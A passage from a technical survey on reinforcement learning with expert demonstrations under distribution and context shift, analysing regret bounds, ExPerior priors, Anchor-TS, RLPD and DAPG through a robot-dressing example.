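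These results are better than the theory predicts. A 70-point difference in success rate gives $\nu = 1.4$, and at full size the bias term would start at about 28. The method caps its estimates at 20, so the old data should have had almost no effect. The researchers set the scale of the bonuses to 0.01, which may also have reduced the bias term. The experiments may therefore have tested a less conservative method than the one with the guarantee.

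MAX-LCB-VI also beat its reward-only baseline and stayed stable as the shift grew. A method that ignored the bias got much worse when the number of old episodes rose to 1,000.

In one comparison particularly relevant to demonstrations, the researchers computed the best policy for deployment, ran it in the old environment and used the resulting episodes as old data. These episodes led to better final policies than episodes of random actions did, for every dataset size and shift they tried. A real caregiver would instead have learned what works best in the old clinic, which may not be best in the new one.

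### Guessing the bound

When nobody knows a valid bound, Wu and colleagues propose trying several guesses and favouring those that yield more reward. For each state, action and step, a selector chooses among about $\log(2H)$ guesses of the bias allowance $H\nu$. MIN-UCB-VI runs for an episode with the chosen guesses, and each selector then adjusts its probabilities.

According to their Theorem 5, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

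$$\min\left\{H^2SA\sqrt K,\;\; K^{3/2}\Big(\tilde\nu_{\max}^2+\frac{H^3}{\tau_*^2}\Big)\right\}.$$

Here $\tilde\nu_{\max}$ is the largest $\tilde\nu$, and $\tau_*$ is the total number of old and new visits that every pair can reach if the robot spreads its new visits as evenly as possible.

If the old data are misleading, only the first expression gives a useful limit on the robot's loss. The reward-only rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so not knowing the bound makes the guarantee worse by a factor of $H\sqrt{SA}$. With 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this factor is 160. Over 10,000 episodes, the reward-only rate is 16,000 and the guarantee with guessing is 2.56 million. The robot can't lose more than 200,000 in that time, so the guarantee is uninformative. It falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 1.6 million episodes.

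The factor comes from *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020), which analyses master algorithms that pick one of several learning algorithms in each round. If the best of these has regret $c\sqrt K$ when it runs alone, a master called CORRAL has regret of order $c^2\sqrt K$ when $c$ is unknown. Wu and colleagues use this rate but attribute it to a different master, EXP3.P, whose rate is $cK^{2/3}$. With the correct rate for EXP3.P, not knowing $c$ would multiply regret by 4.6 instead of 160 at 10,000 episodes, although this factor grows with $K$.

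Part of CORRAL's penalty also comes from the reward's scale. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the reward noise has a scale of 1, but an episode's total reward here can vary by up to $H$. Dividing the total by $H$ before applying their result lowers the penalty from $H\sqrt{SA}$ to $\sqrt{SA}$, which is 8 in this example.

### Does guessing get around the impossibility theorem?

The second expression in Theorem 5, which appears to imply large gains from accurate old data, contains an error. With no old data, $\tilde\nu_{\max}$ can be zero and $\tau_*$ is $KH/(SA)$, so the expression becomes $H(SA)^2/\sqrt K$. This shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes $K$ grows, which is impossible because total regret can't fall.

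The square on $\tau_*$ seems to be the mistake. Applying CORRAL's rate to the regret bound for MIN-UCB-VI gives

$$K^{3/2}H^2\Big(\tilde\nu_{\max}^2+\frac{H}{\tau_*}\Big)$$

instead. Without old data or a shift, this equals $H^2SA\sqrt K$, the same as the first expression.

Even the corrected formula goes to zero when the old data are accurate and unlimited. If that were right, the method would have almost no regret with such data and still have regret of order $\sqrt K$ when the data are misleading. Cheung and Lyu's theorem rules out this combination.

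Selecting among the algorithms also adds regret. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, in general, no master can have regret below order $\sqrt K$, even if one of its algorithms has regret of only $\log K$. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) describes a similar limit for cases where a slower algorithm shares the best action with a faster one. This is the case here because all the guesses are about the same task.

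With this minimum included, the results no longer conflict. In a bandit with four actions and 10,000 rounds, the reward-only worst-case rate $\sqrt{AT}$ is 200. Guessing gives a rate that ranges from half of this, $\sqrt T=100$, when the old data are accurate and plentiful, to double, $A\sqrt T=400$, when they are misleading.

This improves only on the worst-case rate. With two holds and a gap of 0.5, UCB's rate $\log T/\Delta$ is about 18, well below the regret of 100 that guessing incurs even with perfect old data. Cheung and Lyu's theorem is about beating UCB on problems with clear gaps like this one, which guessing does not do.

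### One selector or many?

Another problem is that Pacchiano and colleagues prove their result for one master that chooses among complete learning algorithms, but Wu and colleagues apply it to a separate selector for every state, action and step (1,280 selectors in the example). A guess for one state-action pair is not a learning algorithm with its own regret bound. The reward after each choice also depends on what the other 1,279 selectors chose.

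The selectors can easily block one another. Suppose the best outcome requires ten moves in a row, and the old data wrongly show that each of them fails. The robot makes a move only if the selector for that move picks a guess large enough to outweigh the old data. If one guess in five is large enough and the selectors start by choosing at random, all ten pick a large enough guess in about one episode in 10 million. Until that happens, a selector gets no higher reward for picking a large enough guess, because another selector stops the attempt. With a single selector for the whole task, the robot would make all ten moves in one episode out of five.

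The guarantee for one master therefore doesn't cover the method as Wu and colleagues describe it, and their experiments test only the versions with a known bound. To stay closer to the theorem, an engineer could use one guess for the whole task and switch between complete copies of MIN-UCB-VI from one episode to the next. The robot would then have to rely on the old data equally for every pull, even if only some of the pulls had changed.

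## Using demonstrations as a prior when the context stays hidden

Reweighting the demonstrations works when the robot can see each patient's impairment in deployment. Otherwise, the robot has to infer the impairment from which movements succeed, which is possible only if it dresses the same patient many times. If it dressed a new patient every morning and could see no difference between patients, the previous day's results would not help it choose a hold.

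Suppose each robot works in one patient's home and dresses that person every morning. For a patient with context $x_1$, hold $b$ succeeds on 70% of mornings and hold $c$ on 30%. For a patient with context $x_2$, the rates are swapped. As before, 70% of the caregiver's recordings show $b$.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, which bandit researchers call Thompson sampling, keeps a probability for every task the learner might be facing. Before each episode, the learner draws one task at random according to these probabilities and acts optimally for it. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

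$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,\Pr(\text{outcome}_t\mid a_t,x)}{\sum_{x'}p_t(x')\,\Pr(\text{outcome}_t\mid a_t,x')}.$$

The starting probabilities are called the prior. If the robot gives $x_1$ a prior probability of 70%, it has a 70% chance of using $b$ on the first morning. If $b$ fails, the probability of $x_1$ falls to 50%, and if $b$ succeeds, it rises to 84%. The robot experiments while it is unsure and gradually stops as evidence builds up.

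### How ExPerior turns demonstrations into a prior

The robot's makers need a way to estimate the 70%. In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues propose ExPerior (short for Experts-as-Priors), which estimates the prior from demonstrations that don't include contexts or rewards. This is a form of empirical Bayes, in which the prior comes from data instead of someone's beliefs.

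For any candidate prior $\mu$, the probability of a recording $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau;\mu)=\sum_x\mu(x)\,\rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}p_E(a_h\mid s_h,x)\,P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h,x),$$

where $\rho(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting state. The expert is nearly optimal and chooses actions with probability

$$p_E(a\mid s,x)\;\propto\;\exp\{\beta\,Q_x(s,a)\}.$$

$Q_x(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ is the expert's competence, which the learner has to know. In the two-hold example, an expert with $\beta=10$ picks the right hold 98% of the time and one with $\beta=1$ picks it 60% of the time.

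The parametric version of ExPerior assumes the prior belongs to a known family, such as the Beta distributions, and picks the member that makes the recordings most probable. With a perfect expert and two contexts, the chosen prior gives $x_1$ a probability of 70%.

Often many priors fit equally well, because the recordings show which hold was best for a patient but not how often it succeeded. The maximum-entropy version therefore starts from an uninformative reference prior $\mu_0$ and moves away from it only as far as the recordings require. This amounts to minimising

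$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\tau_i;\mu),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $N$ is the number of recordings and $\lambda$ sets how closely the prior follows them. Balazadeh and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand. If the reference gives each context 50%, the weight on $x_1$ comes out at 60% for $\lambda=1$ and 68% for $\lambda=10$.

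### Entropy and the cost of not seeing the context

If the caregiver did the same thing for every patient, the hidden context hardly matters and the robot can copy the caregiver. Balazadeh and colleagues suggest measuring how much the context matters with the entropy of the expert's actions, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of recordings that show action $a$. The entropy is zero if every recording shows the same action and $\log K$ if all $K$ actions are equally common. In their bandit experiments, ExPerior's regret rose almost linearly with the entropy of the optimal action.

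They have no regret theorem for ExPerior itself. They prove one for a simpler method that tries each action in proportion to its share of the recordings and drops an action once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. For two actions, with $p$ the share of the more common one, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ times

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\sqrt p+\sqrt{1-p}\big).$$

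| Share of recordings showing $b$ | Entropy | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.22 |

When the expert used all $K$ actions equally often, the bound is $K$ times worse than that of ordinary elimination. The theorem also assumes a perfect expert and recordings in exactly the right proportions. The method never tries an action that is missing from the recordings, so its regret would grow without limit for a patient who needs such an action.

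Entropy also ignores how much the choice matters, so it is high even when two equally common holds work almost equally well for everyone. And it can't distinguish a varied group of patients from a careless expert. Recordings with 70% $b$ could come from a perfect expert with two kinds of patient, or equally from an expert with $\beta\approx2.1$ whose patients all had $x_1$. In the second case, the right prior weight on $x_2$ is zero instead of 30%. Longer recordings can help, since a careless expert varies within an episode, while a perfect one who varies only between patients does not.

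### ExPerior in bandits and grid worlds

The main bandit experiment had ten actions, each of which either succeeded or failed. Balazadeh and colleagues used up to 64 different distributions of tasks, with 128 tasks and 1,000 demonstrations for each. The next table gives average regret, with the distributions grouped by the entropy of the optimal action.

| Prior used for posterior sampling | Low entropy | Medium entropy | High entropy |
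|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| ExPerior, parametric (Beta) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| True prior, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| ExPerior, maximum entropy | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Parametric, wrong family (Gamma) | 39.3 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| Parametric, wrong family (normal) | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |

Both versions of ExPerior came close to the true prior when they used the same kind of sampling. The maximum-entropy version needs approximate sampling because its posterior is too hard to sample exactly, and this seems to account for most of its extra regret. But it is the safer choice when nobody knows the right family of priors. The parametric version did well because the true distributions were Beta distributions, and with a normal prior its regret was at least about 20 times as high.

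A wrong guess about the expert's competence harmed performance less. In a separate test with perfect experts, the parametric version's regret was between 8.5 and 11.2 for assumed values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, compared with 8.5 for the true prior. With experts who chose entirely at random, its regret was between 22.8 and 40.1.

For tasks with many steps, ExPerior uses the demonstrations to initialise a group of neural networks, each estimating $Q$ for one possible task. In each episode, the learner follows one network picked at random, then trains the networks on what happened. One test was Deep Sea, a 30-by-30 grid where the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. If the goal is in the bottom right corner, the agent has to go right every time, which random moves would achieve less than once in 500 million episodes.

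The goal was in the bottom-right corner in one case, and at a random place in the rightmost quarter, the rightmost half or the whole of the bottom row in the other three. With 1,000 optimal demonstrations, ExPerior earned more reward over 2,000 episodes, averaged across 30 runs, than the same networks without demonstrations in all four cases. Its advantage shrank as the goal's location became more varied, as in the bandit results.

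The Frozen Lake experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden hazard that carried a 100-point penalty. With nine possible hazard locations and experts of competence $\beta=1$, the maximum-entropy version of ExPerior reached the optimal score of 6.0, the parametric version scored −4.3, and the networks without demonstrations scored −23.3. When the experts were nearly random ($\beta=0.1$), both versions of ExPerior scored about −23, while ExPLORe, a method that assigns optimistic made-up rewards to the demonstrations, still scored 6.0. With two possible locations, ExPLORe scored −30.7 and the maximum-entropy version scored 11.5.

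In this experiment the hazard moved at the start of every episode, so earlier episodes gave no information about where it was. The hazard had nine possible locations and the grid has nine interior squares, so a learner could avoid it by going around the edge. The result therefore shows that the demonstrations helped the learner find a generally safe route, but it doesn't test whether the learner can work out a lasting hidden context, which the dressing robot has to do.

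### Experts of known or estimated competence

Earlier methods also used demonstrations as a prior, but for an expert and a learner in the same environment. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies the prior probability of each possible environment by the probability that an expert of known competence would have produced the recordings there. The recorded actions then count as evidence about which actions are good, as do the recorded outcomes. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process for old data in general, with the probabilities updated on that data becoming the prior for deployment.

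*Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* splits competence into knowledgeability (how accurately the expert knows the rewards) and deliberateness ($\beta$). The researchers estimate $\beta$ by maximum likelihood or by dividing a constant by the entropy of the expert's actions. Under the entropy estimate, varied actions suggest a careless expert, whereas in ExPerior they suggest varied patients. The estimate of $\beta$ would therefore be too low for a competent caregiver who had a mix of patients. Knowledgeability can't really be estimated from a single environment, but the method still clearly beat the reward-only baseline when the researchers assumed the wrong value for it.

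Modelling the expert can greatly reduce regret. *Informed Posterior Sampling* tested this on a chain of 25 states with a small reward near one end and a large one at the other. With 250 recorded steps, the method's regret over 100,000 steps was 108. The same algorithm had a regret of 33,500 when it used the recordings only to learn what actions lead to. A different algorithm that used them the same way had a regret of 314, and the best method that learned from reward alone had 4,600.

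In the theory behind the method, regret grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the first task the learner draws has a different optimal policy from the true one. More demonstrations from a good expert make $\varepsilon$ shrink quickly. But this assumes the expert and the learner face the same task, so more recordings from patients with $x_1$ would only make the robot more certain of the wrong hold for a patient with $x_2$.

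### When the mix of patients is different

ExPerior allows each demonstration to come from a different task, but it assumes no context shift. If that assumption holds, posterior sampling has a strong guarantee. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that its average regret over $n$ rounds with $K$ actions is at most $14\sqrt{nK}$ for any prior, as long as the tasks come from that prior.

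Suppose instead that 99% of the caregiver's patients had $x_1$, but half of the patients in deployment have $x_2$. If a patient has $x_2$, the robot starts with a probability of only 1% on $x_2$. Each morning's result multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3, so $x_2$ becomes the more likely context once the results for it outnumber the results against it by six, which takes 15 mornings on average. The table below gives the expected number of mornings on which the robot uses the wrong hold, over unlimited time.

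| Prior weight on $x_2$ | Patient with $x_1$ | Patient with $x_2$ | Average if half have $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0 | every morning | half of all mornings |

The wrong prior doubles the average number of bad mornings compared with ignoring the recordings and starting at 50%. Patients with $x_1$ do slightly better, but patients with $x_2$ do worse. The entropy of the recordings would not help detect this problem, since its value of 0.06 suggests that the hidden context barely matters.

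A prior weight of zero is much worse than a weight of 1%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever the robot observes. The robot would keep using $b$ every morning for a patient who needs $c$, which would cause about 146 extra failures a year.

Such a zero can arise even when $x_2$ was common among the caregiver's patients. Suppose the makers assume $\beta=1$ for a caregiver who was in fact perfect. Under this assumption, $b$ would appear in only 60% of the recordings even if every patient were an $x_1$ patient. It actually appears in 70%, so the maximum-likelihood fit over the two contexts puts all the weight on $x_1$.

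The maximum-entropy version avoids exact zeros as long as the reference prior has none. If every recording showed $b$, it would assign $x_2$ a probability of 22% for $\lambda=1$ and about 1 in 22,000 for $\lambda=10$. The robot could recover even from the smaller probability in about 30 mornings on average, because both holds provide evidence about the patient.

Recovery takes much longer when the favoured action provides no such evidence. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, build their hardest case this way. In the dressing task, the favoured action could be a cautious hold that succeeds half the time for everyone, while $c$ succeeds 70% of the time with $x_2$ and 30% with $x_1$. A robot that initially assigns 1% probability to $x_2$ has a 99% chance of choosing the cautious hold each morning, and learns nothing about the patient when it does. It first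 tries $c$ after 100 mornings on average. If that attempt fails, which has a 30% chance even for a patient with $x_2$, the next one takes another 232 mornings on average.

Liu and Li prove that with two actions and two possible tasks, worst-case regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T/p}$ when the true task has a small prior weight $p$. Lowering $p$ from 50% to 1% therefore multiplies this regret by about 7.

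Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, limit the harm from small errors in the prior. Over $H$ rounds, posterior sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

$$2H^2\,B\;\mathrm{TV}(\text{true prior},\,\text{assumed prior})$$

in expected reward, where TV is the total variation distance and $B$ is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. For an error of one percentage point over ten mornings, the two-hold robot loses at most 0.8 successes. The bound says nothing useful over a year unless the prior is accurate to within about 0.14 percentage points, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the dependence on $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

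A bound on the shift is more useful over long periods. If no context is more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in the prior, average regret in deployment is at most $M$ times the average regret under the prior, because each context's regret counts at most $M$ times as much. In the example, $M$ is 50 and the bound is 6.7 extra failures per patient, compared with an actual average of 3.4. If a deployment context is missing from the prior, $M$ is infinite and there is no bound, so the support condition is needed here too.

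Engineers can protect against zeros in the learned prior by mixing it with an uninformative one. If the recordings give $x_2$ no weight, a blend of 90% learned prior and 10% even odds raises its weight to 5%. As the table shows, this adds only about 0.6 bad mornings for a patient with $x_1$, while a patient with $x_2$ has about 12 bad mornings instead of one every day. Mixing only works for contexts on the list. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the behaviour of posterior sampling is still poorly understood when the true context is not on the list.

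### Newer methods

No published successor to ExPerior appears to drop the assumption that both sets of contexts come from the same distribution. The closest method that allows a shift is Anchor-TS (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*). It is for bandits and, like MIN-UCB, needs old data with rewards and a known bias bound for each action.

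For each action, Anchor-TS computes the average of the new rewards, a random draw based on the new rewards alone, and a random draw based on old and new rewards together, which it shifts upwards to allow for the bias. It scores the action by the median of the three, which limits the influence of very wrong old data. Suppose the new average for $c$ is 0.50 and the draw from new data is 0.62. If the combined draw is 0.55, the score is 0.55, but if misleading old data push the combined draw to 0.90, the score is 0.62.

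Anchor-TS's regret bound also improves when there are many old records of the best action, which a good expert provides. MIN-UCB's bound improves only with records of inferior actions. However, Anchor-TS has a stricter condition for benefiting from records of inferior actions. In the earlier example, where 100 unshifted scores for $c$ replaced 36 new tries, the corresponding term for Anchor-TS gives no reduction in new tries.

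Li and colleagues tested Anchor-TS with ten actions and 2,000 old rewards that made the best action look worst. Over 10,000 rounds and 50 runs per setting, it had lower regret than MIN-UCB and the reward-only methods in every comparison with biased data. In most of these tests the bias bound equaled the true bias, which an engineer would rarely know.

Other researchers train a neural network to do the inference. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a model to predict the next outcome, use it to generate all the outcomes the learner hasn't seen, and pick the action that looks best in the generated data. They prove that regret is small if the model predicts well. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) has a similar bound, in which an inaccurate model adds regret in each round that does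 not shrink with time. A bad prior can have the same effect for the same reason.

A decision-pretrained transformer instead learns from many training tasks labelled with their optimal actions. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough network, it acts as a posterior sampler. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained networks do so in practice. In a bandit, the order of past results shouldn't affect a posterior sampler's choices, but the networks' action probabilities consistently changed when the results were reordered. This happened even when the networks' regret was close to that of Thompson sampling, so good performance on familiar tasks doesn't justify relying on the guarantees for posterior sampling.

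*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) adds an exploration term to the training of such networks. This narrowed the performance gap between familiar and shifted bandit tasks, but the researchers don't consider it a complete solution. They recommend modelling the uncertainty at each step, as Bayesian sampling does.

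## Setting the weight of the demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning

Most of the guarantees so far cover tasks with few states or contexts. A robot that works from cameras and touch sensors almost never sees the same state twice, so it needs neural networks to estimate how good each action is. Its makers must decide how strongly the demonstrations should influence the networks' training, and for how long. The simplest approach, which also relies most on the expert, is to treat the demonstrations as if they were the robot's own experience.

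### Recordings in the replay buffer

Many deep reinforcement learning methods train a value network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robot stores every transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains the network repeatedly on samples from it. For each transition, the network's output should match the target

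$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The target doesn't depend on who chose the action, so the caregiver's transitions can go into the same buffer. The makers would have to add rewards to these transitions, for example by checking when the sleeve reached the hand in each recording.

*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method of this kind called Hybrid Q-learning. In each round, the robot acts on its current value estimates and collects new transitions. It then refits the estimates to all recorded and new transitions by least squares, working backwards from the last step of the episode. There are always at least as many recorded transitions as new ones, so refitting doesn't erase what the network has learned about the states the expert visited.

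The method finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum using a number of samples, recorded and new together, of order

$$\frac{C^2\,V_{\max}^2\,H^3\,d\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the maximum total reward in an episode, $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $d$ is a measure of the task's complexity. The transfer coefficient $C$ measures how well the recordings cover a near-optimal policy. It is small if any value function that fits the recordings must also be accurate, on average, in the states that policy visits.

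The proof has two cases. If the value estimates are accurate both on the recordings and in the states the robot itself reaches, the robot's policy is about as good as any policy the recordings cover. If they are inaccurate in the robot's own states, the robot has just collected the data that will correct them, so it needs no separate exploration strategy. Song and colleagues present this as a computational benefit, and cite earlier work in which recordings brought no statistical gain in tasks whose states fit in a small table.

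Poor recordings do limited damage. Replacing half of the data with random behaviour at most doubles $C^2$, because the good half still counts for half of the fit. Song and colleagues tested such a mixture on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. With 100,000 recorded transitions, Hybrid Q-learning learned nearly ten times as fast as an exploration method designed for hard games like this one. Behaviour cloning did reasonably well on the better datasets but failed completely when half the data was random.

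But if none of the recordings show a good policy, the guarantee can be much worse than that of learning from reward alone, as *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a practical version, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data). Half of every training batch comes from the recordings and half from the robot's own buffer. The robot updates its networks many times per step and uses ten value networks instead of one or two. It also applies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each value network so that no estimate can exceed the size of its final layer of weights. This bound prevents enormous value estimates for actions that are not in the training data.

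RLPD has no convergence guarantee, but it matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 simulated tasks, with ten runs per task. On one task, opening a door with a robot hand, it scored 2.5 times the best previous result. RLPD still beat earlier work on the hand tasks when Ball and colleagues cut the data from 500 recordings to 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of these tasks with the 22 demonstrations.

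*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm, partly because RLPD can easily incorporate demonstrations and then keep improving with practice. This makes sense when people record the demonstrations on the same robot in the same room, but the dressing robot's makers can't assume those conditions.

### Why a recorded transition can be wrong

Hybrid Q-learning's guarantee requires the recorded next states to follow the same probabilities as in deployment. Suppose the caregiver's pull left the sleeve free 90% of the time on the old gowns but leaves it free only 60% of the time on the new clinic's stickier gowns. A gentler pull, which the caregiver never used, works 70% of the time on both. Each episode is a single pull, and a free sleeve earns a reward of 1.

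If recordings make up a share $w$ of the data on the caregiver's pull, the network's estimate for that pull is $0.9w+0.6(1-w)$. When half of every batch comes from the recordings, $w$ is at least one half, so the estimate never falls below 0.75. The robot therefore chooses the caregiver's pull over the gentler one and loses 0.1 per patient, however long it practises.

In a task with many steps, the fitted values satisfy

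$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[w\,P_e(s'\mid s,a)+(1-w)\,P_o(s'\mid s,a)\big]\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $P_e$ and $P_o$ are the transition probabilities in the expert's environment and in deployment, and $w$ can differ between state-action pairs. The robot is planning for a clinic that doesn't exist, with gowns somewhere between the old and the new.

Lowering the recordings' share of each batch helps only partly. At 25%, the robot would still use the caregiver's pull on about two thirds of patients, and at 10% on about 22%. Whenever it switches to the gentler pull, it stops collecting evidence against the caregiver's pull, so the recordings regain their influence on its estimate of how well that pull works.

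If the makers instead load 100 recordings into the buffer at the start and let new data accumulate, the robot switches permanently after trying the caregiver's pull about 200 times. Ball and colleagues found that loading the buffer this way was less sample-efficient than using fixed half-and-half batches, and that RLPD was not very sensitive to the exact share. Neither finding carries over to a dynamics shift, where keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in every batch makes the error permanent. HySRL avoids this problem by relearning the state-action pairs that have changed.

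Missing context causes a similar error even when the dynamics are the same for each kind of patient. Suppose hold $b$ always works for patients with $x_1$ and never for those with $x_2$, while hold $c$ works for 80% of patients with $x_2$. The caregiver used $b$ only on patients for whom it worked, so every recording of $b$ ends in success. The value network needs the patient's context as an input, but the recordings don't contain it.

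If the makers fill in each patient's context at random from the deployment mix, some successes with $b$ will appear to come from patients with $x_2$. With half-and-half batches, the robot then uses $b$ on these patients a quarter as often as $b$ appears in the recordings, or 17.5% of the time if $b$ appears in 70% of recorded episodes. The error grows with the share of the caregiver's patients who needed $b$, so a context shift can make it worse.

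### Letting the imitation fade

An alternative is to keep the recordings out of the value estimates and use them only to pull the policy towards the expert's actions. Engineers can then weaken the pull over time. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced an influential method of this kind, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient). It first clones the expert and then improves the policy in rounds. In round $k$, the policy moves in the direction

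$$\sum_{\text{practice}}A(s,a)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\lambda_0\lambda_1^k A_{\max}\sum_{\text{recordings}}\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in state $s$, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in the current round. The first sum raises the probability of actions that turned out well, and the second raises the probability of the expert's recorded actions.

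With the researchers' settings, $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $\lambda_1=0.95$, the scheduled part of the weight falls to a tenth of its starting value in 45 rounds. Each round was 200 two-second attempts, so this takes five hours of robot time. The schedule assumes that the expert is at least as good as the robot at first and that the robot later catches up.

The tasks were to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail with a simulated hand, using 25 demonstrations per task. When the only reward was for finishing the task, learning from scratch succeeded only with the pen. The cloned policies usually failed too. They could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. DAPG, which used both the demonstrations and the reward, learned the tasks, and its policy for moving the ball coped better with changes in the ball's size and mass than one trained from a carefully designed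 reward. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) then used DAPG to speed up learning on real robot hands.

Fading the weight of the demonstrations limits the lasting harm from a context shift. Suppose 70% of the recordings show $b$, and the imitation term can't account for the patient's impairment. If the policy maximises average reward plus $w$ times the average log-likelihood of the recorded choices, it uses $b$ on 45% of the patients who need $c$ when $w=1$. This falls to 6.8% at $w=0.1$, roughly where DAPG starts if the largest advantage is 1, and to 0.7% at $w=0.01$. As $w$ fades to 0, only the reward determines the policy, much as in the earlier fallback bound for small $\lambda$.

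However, the schedule is the same whether the demonstrations are excellent or misleading. The robot would follow misleading demonstrations most closely with its first patients, while excellent ones may lose their influence too soon if the task is slow to learn. The formula also gives the demonstrations no weight in a round where every attempt fails equally, since $A_{\max}$ is then zero, so the first successes have to come from the cloning at the start.

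Fading the demonstrations' weight doesn't help either if the robot trains in one place and is deployed in another. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy trained to move a ball within a region 0.3 m wide succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% of the time in a region 0.5 m wide.

### Balancing average reward and average bonus

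Tennenholtz and colleagues chose the weight by a ratio instead of a schedule. The robot learns from the combined reward $(1-\lambda)r+\lambda g$, where $g$ is the imitation bonus and

$$\lambda=\frac{\bar r}{\bar r+\bar g}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar g$ are the average reward and the average bonus in the replay buffer. This choice of $\lambda$ gives $(1-\lambda)\bar r=\lambda\bar g$, so the reward and the bonus contribute equally on average. The engineer doesn't have to search for a good weight in each new task, which was the reason for the rule.

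| Average reward | Average bonus | Weight on the bonus | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The demonstrations therefore have hardly any weight when the robot rarely succeeds and most needs guidance, which is the opposite of DAPG's schedule. The rule also works only if both averages are positive, as the last row shows. A correctly signed imitation bonus tends to be negative on average, because it penalises the robot for doing things the expert did less often. The printed rule would then reward failure, so an implementation has to use absolute values or some other correction.

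The rule can also reinforce a mistake. If the robot starts to copy recordings with the wrong mix of patients, the bonus shrinks in magnitude because there is less left to correct. If the formula uses absolute values, this further increases the weight on the recordings. Reweighting the recordings to match the deployment mix would remove most of this danger, but the ratio can't be used to detect it.

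In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) have the robot decide when to imitate rather than how much. They train a network to distinguish expert data from other recordings of unknown quality, and the robot clones the examples that look most like expert data. In deployment, the robot treats its own experience as more recordings of unknown quality and updates only when it detects a shift. The method outperformed the baselines on simulated robots in environments with added noise.

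But it uses no reward, and Yoon and Seo designed it for unfamiliar states, not for changed dynamics. Under a hidden context shift, a robot that gave the wrong hold to every patient could still look exactly like the expert, as the swapped policy did in the two-context example.

### Choosing the weight by measured reward

Reward can show directly whether the demonstrations are useful. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) uses it this way for tasks with a single choice per episode. The learner starts with labelled examples, which give the reward for every action in a context. In new cases, it sees only the reward for the action it chose. The labels may be wrong for these cases by an unknown amount.

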